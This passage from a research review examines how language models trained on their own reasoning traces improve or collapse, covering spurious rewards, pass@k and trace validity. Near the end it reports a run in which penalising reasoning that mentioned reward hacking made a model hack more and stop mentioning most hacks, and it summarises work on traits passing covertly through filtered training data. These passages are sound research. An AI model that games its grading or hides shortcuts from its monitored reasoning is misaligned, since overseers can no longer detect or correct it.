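A model can also collapse when the reward is reliable. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on programming problems and used an outside program to grade the code. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. That was a single run, but the share also rose and then fell in shorter runs with other random seeds and a 3B model.

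Lin blames excessive optimisation, which narrows the model's outputs until it loses general coding habits. After ten successive runs of 20 steps each, the 7B model solved 11.8% of problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, and 20.7% with GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same question. Even with GRPO, accuracy ended a typical run about 17 points below its peak.

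A collapse therefore does not prove that the reward caused it. Shafayat and colleagues have better evidence that the vote caused the collapse, because the model kept improving when trained with correct answers in the same setup.

He et al. tried a reward between these extremes. They had a model check its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, against the rules. This worked better than rewarding low entropy, and accuracy kept rising even after the checks became less reliable for a while. They class the reward as external, although the same model does the checking. A Countdown solution, like a sudoku solution, is much easier to check than to find, but the model must be able to follow the checking instructions. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

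### Random and wrong rewards

The early gains are also hard to interpret because some models improve with rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured the gain on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
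| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

On this model and test, then, training on the majority vote raised the score only about six points more than training on random rewards. Zuo and colleagues' largest gains and all of Shafayat and colleagues' results come from this model's family. TTRL's 15-point gain for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 is more convincing, because random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse.

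Researchers disagree about why random rewards help. *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen habits that are already common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, even when it cannot run the code. The Interconnects newsletter article *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of responses containing code rose from about 65% to over 90%, and that accuracy rose with it.

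Memorisation is another explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, and found that only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that false rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.

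Neither account explains all the results. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the clipping effect too small to provide a signal and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), false rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic puzzle.

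How far a model has been trained matters as well as its family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) ran reinforcement learning from successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model, on synthetic grade-school problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy only when they started from checkpoints near the end of training. This suggests that random rewards bring out a skill the model has already nearly acquired.

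### Model collapse from generated data

"Model collapse" has an older meaning, which Shumailov and colleagues made well known in 2024. When each generation of a model learns to imitate text from the one before, rare content gradually disappears, even if nobody rewards agreement or confidence. If one sentence in a hundred uses a certain word and the next model trains on 100 generated sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. A model that learned only from those sentences could not recover it.

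When a model is trained on majority votes, the main problem is that the reward itself pushes the model towards agreement, even if all the questions are real. Sampling errors matter less. Shafayat and colleagues note that their method does not fine-tune the model directly on its own text, and they leave open how far the findings about generated data apply to their method.

Shafayat and colleagues cite two remedies for the older problem. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) keep the real data and add generated data to it, and Feng and colleagues (2025) verify generated data before training on it. Keeping real text preserves rare content in the training set, but adding more real questions would not stop a model from giving the same answer to all of them. Verification addresses both problems because it rejects wrong answers, however often the model repeats them.

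## Does training on its own traces give a model new abilities or bring out existing ones?

A reliable check avoids rewarding wrong answers, but it can reward only solutions the model has already written. Training may therefore only make solutions within the base model's reach more likely, which is called *amplification*. If the trained model solves problems that the base model could not reach, that is *extension*. Most of the short training runs studied look like amplification. The trained model does better on its first attempt, but the base model catches up when both get hundreds of attempts. There is also decent evidence of extension, mostly from longer training and from tasks that combine several skills. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as out of reach.

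### Measuring reach with pass@k

Accuracy on a single attempt can't show whether training gave a model a new ability or brought out an existing one, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, as will a model that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. They set k in the hundreds to estimate which problems a model can solve at all.

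If every attempt at a problem has the same chance p of success, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average the results. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen samples are wrong. With four samples, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%.

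Suppose half the problems on a test are easier and half are harder. The base model solves each easier problem on 20% of attempts and each harder one on 1%. Training raises the rate to 40% on the easier problems but lowers it to 0.2% on the harder ones (these numbers are invented).

| | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 31.5% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| Trained model | 20.1% | 43.9% | 51.6% | 70.1% |

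The trained model is almost twice as accurate as the base model on the first attempt. By k = 16 the base model is ahead, because it has begun to solve some of the harder problems.

Zhang and colleagues measured a milder version of this on 120 AIME problems, using Qwen3-4B before and after RLVR.

| | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
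| After RLVR | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

The trained model leads by 9.5 points at k = 1, but the lead disappears by k = 256. Training seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, although equal totals could also result from gains on some problems and losses on others.

### Evidence for amplification

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for amplification. It compared base models with versions trained with RLVR, mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama-3.1-8B, on six mathematics benchmarks ranging from GSM8K to AIME 2024. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems,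 the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Programming tests and mathematics problems with images gave similar curves.

On AIME 2024, the base model also solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. It assigned quite high probabilities to the tokens in the trained model's traces, though this check used only two problems with 16 responses each.

In a separate run, Yue and colleagues followed one model through training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 kept falling. Less varied output explains part of the drop in pass@256. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

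A base model given hundreds of attempts may reach a correct answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the traces behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time.

| Rarely solved problems with at least one valid trace | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

On GSM8K, at least, the base model was clearly doing more than guessing. The AIME figures cover too few problems to support strong conclusions, and the base model's AIME count leaves out one ambiguous case.

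Distillation gave a different result. A Qwen model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested. This is a useful control because it shows that pass@k can detect new abilities when a teacher supplies new reasoning.

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested an alternative to RLVR, the STaR loop of sampling, filtering and fine-tuning, on small programming puzzles. In each puzzle, the model saw two examples of a text transformation, applied to inputs such as names or dates, and had to write a program that also worked on further examples. An interpreter checked each program exactly, and the loop used no stronger model. Training started from a version of Qwen3-4B that could already write programs in the language used. The table shows the percentage solved in each set of 200 tasks.

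| | Easier tasks, pass@8 | Easier tasks, pass@64 | Harder tasks, pass@8 | Harder tasks, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds | 53.0 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The starting model scored higher than the trained model at pass@64 on both sets in all four training runs. Strozzi also looked for "compounding", where each round helps more than the last, but the gains in these runs shrank. At pass@8, the average gain fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easier tasks, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the harder ones.

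The solutions collected for training became more varied even as coverage fell. The average number of different correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05, so a developer who tracked only that variety would have missed the loss of coverage.

The experiment is small, with one model, one programming language and two rounds. Nothing in the loop rewarded exploration, since it fine-tuned the model only on programs the model had already found. Strozzi acknowledges that a different kind of training might produce other results.

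### Longer training

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported the result that is hardest to reconcile with pure amplification. They ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on varied tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference model, which they replaced periodically so that the model could keep changing. According to Strozzi, pass@k rose at every k, and the trained model solved problems on which the base model had failed in every attempt. On one task, graph colouring, where linked points in a network must have different colours, the trained model could colour larger networks than any in its training data.

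Liu, Diao and colleagues suggested that earlier studies stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of tasks. This is plausible, but longer training alone is unlikely to be enough, since pass@256 fell as training went on in Yue and colleagues' run. The penalty is not an obvious explanation either. When Yue and colleagues added a small one, first-attempt accuracy stayed about the same and pass@128 dropped considerably. The variety of tasks or the changing reference may matter more.

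Strozzi objects that a score of zero can be an accident of small samples. In the programming puzzles, the model solved no tasks of some types only because the test set contained three to five tasks of each type. With more tasks, it solved between 5% and 38% of the same types. Anyone who cites a zero as evidence that training extended a model's abilities should therefore check that the zero holds in a larger sample. But the objection does not explain why pass@k would rise at every k. The ProRL evidence is also less one-sided than that summary suggests, because Liu, Diao and colleagues themselves acknowledged some loss of pass@k.

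### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k overstates base models' reasoning ability because it accepts correct answers with faulty reasoning. The worry is reasonable for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models also give more varied answers than they do after RLVR. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 16 responses to an AIME problem contained an average of 9.4 different final answers before RLVR and 8.0 after.

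Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the trace are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each trace several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as usual. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because the contest took place after the base model's training data ended.

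The advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model found valid solutions within a few attempts, and RLVR did not improve results on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics problems with whole-number answers did not prepare the model for Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers.

How far this overturns the case for amplification depends on how accurate the judge is. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, but because it is a small model, it might still grade a base model's untidy traces more harshly than the more orderly ones RLVR produces. Yue and colleagues' readers found valid traces for most of the rarely solved problems they examined, though very few of those problems came from AIME.

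Programming should be a cleaner test, since a guess will rarely pass a full set of unit tests, but the results also conflict. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which another model, AceReason-Nemotron, kept its lead over its base model as k grew on a later version of the benchmark.

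### New combinations of old skills

Several groups have asked the narrower question of whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests this with Countdown number puzzles. The researchers removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C, such as 8/2 + 3 = 7, along with all four-number puzzles built on that form. After training on the rest, Qwen2.5-1.5B still used the missing form. It learned the three-number version first and the longer ones later.

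The base model could already write expressions of this form, but it hardly ever did so for the puzzles that needed them, even with 512 times the sampling used in training. Training mostly taught the model when to use the form. One can call this amplification because the base model already produced such expressions, but in practice it could not solve these puzzles in any reasonable number of attempts.

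Learning two skills separately does not automatically teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but still failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new strategy.

Training on problems that combine skills works better than training on the separate problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), accuracy on unfamiliar chains of functions was about 5% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15% when the model trained on single functions and to 43% when it trained on chains. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of ordinary problems into longer ones. A 4B model trained on these pairs solved 69% of problems made from three parts, compared with 40% for the same model trained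 on the original problems. These are average accuracies, so they do not show what the weaker model would have achieved with more attempts.

It is less clear whether a model must see examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning begins. In *Select and Improve* (2026), fine-tuning on two-part problems allowed later reinforcement learning to extend the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning on the same longer problems brought no improvement, even though the model had mastered each part. Yuan and colleagues, however, reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it has learned only separately. The two studies used different tasks, and their disagreement is unresolved.

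### Problems with no correct sample

The way RLVR computes its updates helps explain why extension is difficult. GRPO, the method used in most of these studies, samples a group of responses to each problem and gives response i the weight

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If one response in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others gets −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the problem has no effect on the update. STaR has the same limitation, because there is no correct trace to keep.

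The model learns from a group of responses only if the group contains both correct and wrong ones. If each response is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both is 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G. With eight responses, this is 99% when p is one half, about 8% when p is 1%, and less than 0.1% when p is one in 10,000. Problems the model rarely solves, which would extend its abilities, therefore contribute least to training.

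Practice on easier problems may get around this indirectly, by raising the success rate on a harder problem until a correct sample turns up. From then on, the harder problem contributes to training too. This account fits the order in which the Countdown model learned its missing forms, and it may help explain why ProRL needed so many steps.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, took a more direct route. Each of their three rounds had three stages:

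1. Sample up to 256 solutions to every training problem, and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first success.
2. Choose a few problems that the model solves only after more than 32 attempts, or not at all. Have a teacher model write solutions to them, and fine-tune on these.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to suit the model's current level, so that most groups contain some correct responses.

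They tested five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not solved in 256 attempts, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

The teacher wrote only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but the method is still more than self-training because the teacher supplied successful traces on problems where the model had none. Cai and colleagues compare the full method only with the base models and ordinary RLVR, so their results do not show how much of the gain came from the teacher and how much from the choice of problems.

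There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. For one Qwen model, the pass@256 percentages imply 53 unsolved problems before training, while the problem count gives 86. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. One of the five models, which DeepSeek built for long reasoning, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first attempt and 17% of them in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues relied on this same model to judge solutions to contest problems. Something other than ability, such as a limit on response length or the wording of the prompt, may have lowered its scores, and training may have partly fixed that.

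These experiments also show that ordinary RLVR does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. It raised pass@256 in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, lowered it in 6 and left it unchanged in 2. The average change was near zero, but some individual changes were large, including a fall of 18 points for Llama on MATH500 and a rise of 24 points for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025.

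### Abilities already in the base model

If RLVR mostly amplifies existing abilities, we should be able to get much of the improvement from the base model without retraining it. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by changing a base model's activations while it generated text.

The researchers first sorted the sentences in a trained model's traces into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. For each kind, they found a vector that pushes the base model towards that behaviour when added to its internal values. They then ran the two models side by side. Wherever the models' most likely next tokens differed, the trained model's internal values determined which vector to add to the base model, which then generated the token.

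For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering only around 5% to 12% of the tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and trained models on three mathematics benchmarks. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, steering recovered 11% of the gap. This difference supports Yue and colleagues' finding that a teacher's traces add something that reinforcement learning usually does not.

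However, the base model relied on the trained model to select when to take a step and which kind to take, and the vectors came from training on the trained model's tokens. The experiment suggests that the base model can already carry out each step and that reinforcement learning teaches it when to do so. This is similar to what happened in Countdown.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simpler mixture, generating text with Qwen3-4B's base version but using the RLVR version's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of RLVR's gain in first-attempt accuracy on AIME. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the RLVR version's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain.

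The other choices are harder to imitate. The trained model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted that word by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In the successful responses they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording with no visible link to checking or reflection.

The mixture also solved more problems than the trained model. Its pass@256 was 67.5%, compared with 61.4% after RLVR and 61.6% for the base model, although the lead over the base model could be due to chance. RLVR's better choices therefore don't require the loss of variety that often comes with it, since a program can use most of those choices and keep much of the variety.

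Sampling methods offer evidence that doesn't depend on further training. Karan and Du's power sampling came close to RLVR on MATH500, and its pass@k was higher than the RLVR model's for every k above 1. At large k, it matched the base model's pass@k. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) keeps the accuracy gains and cuts the waiting time by a factor of more than ten.

Power sampling did not match RLVR on AIME, but this is only weak evidence that the base model lacked the ability, because a better sampling method might bring it out. When a sampling method does match RLVR, the base model must already have had the ability.

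Models can even produce CoT without a prompt that asks for it. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024), Wang and Zhou changed only how the program picked the first token. Greedy decoding often gives an answer without reasoning. Wang and Zhou also tried several of the next most probable first tokens and continued greedily from each, and some of the continuations contained step-by-step reasoning. The effect of "Alright" on Qwen3-4B is similar, since in both cases a different opening leads the model into reasoning it can already do.

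### What pass@k cannot settle

No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model is unable to solve a problem. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 independent failures, one can be 95% confident only that the model's success rate is below about 1.2%. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution to any problem. A claim that a model can't solve a problem therefore applies only to a particular number of attempts, prompt, temperature and length limit.

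The choice of budget matters most for long solutions. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model completes the proof 35% of the time. Training has amplified the model's existing ability to take each step, but by any test a researcher could practically run, it has extended the model's abilities to include the whole proof.

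Much of the dispute may come from this difference in scale. Yue and colleagues mostly used problems that a base model can solve within a few hundred attempts, which leaves little room for new abilities to appear. The studies of combined skills used longer chains, where small improvements in each step multiply. Both sets of results could be correct for the tasks they measured.

Pass@k is also a poor guide to practical value. Someone with 256 candidate answers and no way to check them cannot tell which is correct, so a model that succeeds on half its first attempts is far more useful than one that succeeds once in 200. If answers can be checked automatically, for example by a proof checker, the model that solves more problems when given many attempts may be the better choice.

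In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Their training data cannot have contained those proofs, so even if a base model limits what its trained version can do, that limit extends beyond existing human knowledge. But the proofs do not show whether training extended the base model's abilities, because a system that makes many attempts and keeps only what a proof checker accepts could find a new proof even if training had only made good steps more common. To find out, researchers would have to give the base model the same tools and a very large number of attempts at the same problem.

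## Do correct answers make the reasoning fit to train on?

Correct answers do not always make the reasoning fit to train on. A trace can reach the right answer by invalid steps, or a model can settle on an answer first and then write steps that have no influence on it. A filter that compares only final answers keeps both kinds. Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants only accurate answers or also traces that show how the model reached them. Models trained on traces full of wrong numbers, or even on traces from other problems, sometimes answer about as accurately as models trained on valid traces, but their traces are a poor guide to how they reached an answer.

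### Right answers and valid steps

In their paper on Semi-CoT, which filters traces by how well sampled answers agree, He and colleagues split the reliability of a trace into two factors:

P(reliable trace) = P(right answer) × P(valid reasoning | right answer).

If 95% of the accepted answers are right, and 80% of the traces behind right answers are valid, then 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the accepted traces are reliable. Checking against an answer key would ensure that every accepted answer is right, but 20% of the accepted traces would still be invalid, like the one about the penguins.

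The second factor is hard to measure in ordinary prose, because someone has to decide what each sentence means. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using iGSM, a set of artificial school maths problems for which a program can identify the quantities each step needs. In one problem, a manatee has 18 organs of one type and 21 of another, and a salt marsh has 21 manatees. The valid way to count a manatee's organs is to add the 21 organs to the 18. If a trace adds the 21 manatees instead, the total is the same but the step is invalid.

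They trained a small model only on valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations, and then tested it on longer problems.

| Operations | Right answers | Valid traces among right answers | Both right and valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 99.5% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 77.0% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 68.4% | 39.7% |

On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. About half of these traces had no errors in format or arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Most of the rest didn't parse, so 31.6% probably overstates how often the reasoning was wrong. Some of the right answers must also have been luck, since always answering zero would score about 15%.

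Given this trend, a self-training loop would still collect more invalid traces as it moved on to harder problems, even with a perfect answer key.

### Training on corrupted traces

Invalid traces would matter less if models learned just as well from them. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mazes. The valid traces listed the squares a standard search algorithm explored before it found a route. The "swapped" training set paired each maze and its correct route with the trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of mazes solved by models trained from scratch on 500,000 examples.

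| Traces in the training data | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | – |
| Valid | 79.9 | 56.2 |
| From other mazes | 83.3 | 89.1 |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet they did at least as well as the others. Some of their advantage over the model without traces may come from having more positions for computation, which rows of dots also provide. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces was swapped, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues take this to mean that consistency matters more than correctness in the traces.

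They also ran reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. For the model trained on valid traces from mazes with random walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. On mazes without loops, that share stayed around 98%. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make traces worse, but it doesn't always.

Swapped traces did much worse on iGSM. Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the words at the start of each trace and left the rest intact. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

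| Traces in the training data | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |
| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 17.7 |

The swapped model scored 81.7%, below the 87.6% of a model that wrote no trace at all. Most of its successes were on short problems, and on the longest ones it did little better than always answering zero. It is unclear why irrelevant traces help with mazes but not here. Light scrambling did no harm, presumably because most of the calculation was still there, although the program rejected every trace the model wrote.

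Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model that could already do mathematics. They trained it on about 4,600 long traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview, after damaging the traces in various ways. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
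|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 |
| Correct traces | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Shuffling the steps removed most of the gain from training, and deleting or replacing them left the model worse than before training. (The paper gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but that model's four scores average 54.2%.) Using traces with wrong answers reduced the gain by only 3.2 points, mostly because the model solved three fewer of the 30 AIME problems.

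The digit result has a simpler explanation, though. If 70% of the digits are random, the right digit still appears 30% + 7% = 37% of the time and each wrong one only 7%, so the right digit is still easy to learn. Once all the digits are random, there is nothing left to learn, and accuracy collapses.

A model's own mistakes are rarely random in this way. A model that leaves the appetizer out of the restaurant bill may do so nearly every time, and training on those traces would teach it to leave the appetizer out. So experiments with random damage probably understate how much wrong steps harm self-training.

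### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace can also be valid without affecting the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues introduce two measures to study this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

*Causal importance* compares the model's answer with and without the later parts of its trace. Let p_T be the probability of the model's final answer given the whole trace of T tokens, and pₖ the probability if the trace stops after k tokens. Then

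importance = (1/T) Σ JS(pₖ, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the model already gives its answer a probability of 0.9 before the first step, and this never changes, importance is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 until the last token and then jumps to 0.9, importance is about 0.53 bits.

*Sufficiency* tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. A program deletes the stated answer from the trace, and a second model (GPT-4o-mini) works out the answer twice, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

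Neither measure tests whether the steps are right. A trace that forgets the appetizer can score well on both, because the model's wrong answer depends on the trace and a reader can reproduce that answer from it. Importance also penalises careful checking. If the jump from 0.1 to 0.9 comes a tenth of the way through the trace and the model spends the rest checking its work, the score is only about 0.05.

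Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 tasks, including geometry, matrix operations and logic puzzles. Importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

The model may not need a reasoning trace for many of these tasks. On tasks where both measures ended up low, a version trained to answer directly was about five points more accurate than the one trained to reason, while the reasoning version led by 18 points on the other tasks. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a logic puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

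Results were better on the hardest MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the view that reasoning traces work as serial calculation, since hard problems need more of it.

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies:

- **A few expert traces.** On eight tasks where both measures were close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, before starting RLVR. With 64 traces, importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also ended higher with the larger sets of traces.
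- **An extra reward.** They added either importance or sufficiency to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding one generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so they also scored the traces after deleting any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained.

### Influences that a trace leaves out

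A trace may affect the answer and still omit something else that affected it. Yu and colleagues cite 2025 studies by Arcuschin, Matton and others in which traces left out information that had driven the answer.

Some training methods build in this omission. STaR, for example, deletes hints from the stored trace, which then presents the answer as the result of the steps even if the model worked backwards from it. Training on such traces rewards the model for writing a justification that hides where the answer came from.

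Tidy traces can also mislead. Models trained on iGSM usually compute only the quantities a question needs, which earlier researchers took as a sign of planning, but the training questions always ask for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same text, the model more often computed things it didn't need. Nearly all of these belonged to the chain for the original question, so the model was partly following a pattern from its training data. In problems with more irrelevant facts, the share of correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%.

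OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. A model with more control can more easily leave things out.

A developer might try to fix bad reasoning by penalising it wherever it appears in the text. Google did this accidentally in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Terms related to "reward hacking", meaning exploiting the grading instead of doing the task, became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),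 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 1,000 hacks at the start, 112 of them silent, would become 1,260 at the end, about 459 of them silent. This was one small run and did not use a production model, but in a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. A filter that discards traces because they mention a shortcut could have a similar effect, because the shortcuts that remain in the training data are the unmentioned ones.

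### Traits that pass through a filter

Some influences may not be visible in any single trace. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model instructed to love cats continued sequences of numbers. A filter removed everything except the numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers then sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits also passed through code and reasoning traces.

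According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the transfer only happens if the teacher and student share a base model. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises the theorem behind this. If the two models start from the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights, on average, towards the teacher's.

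Self-training normally meets this condition. STaR starts each round of fine-tuning from the original model, but it trains on traces from the latest model, so the reset may not remove an unwanted trait the latest model has picked up.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen models when they used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, but not when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, a student's mentions of wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% under the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without it. They could not examine the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI does not publish its fine-tuning procedure.

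*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) raises a further problem. If a teacher's trait affects which of its outputs pass a filter, the selection itself can carry the trait. A reviewer could then approve every remaining example and still miss the pattern across the set.

### Checking steps, or settling for usefulness

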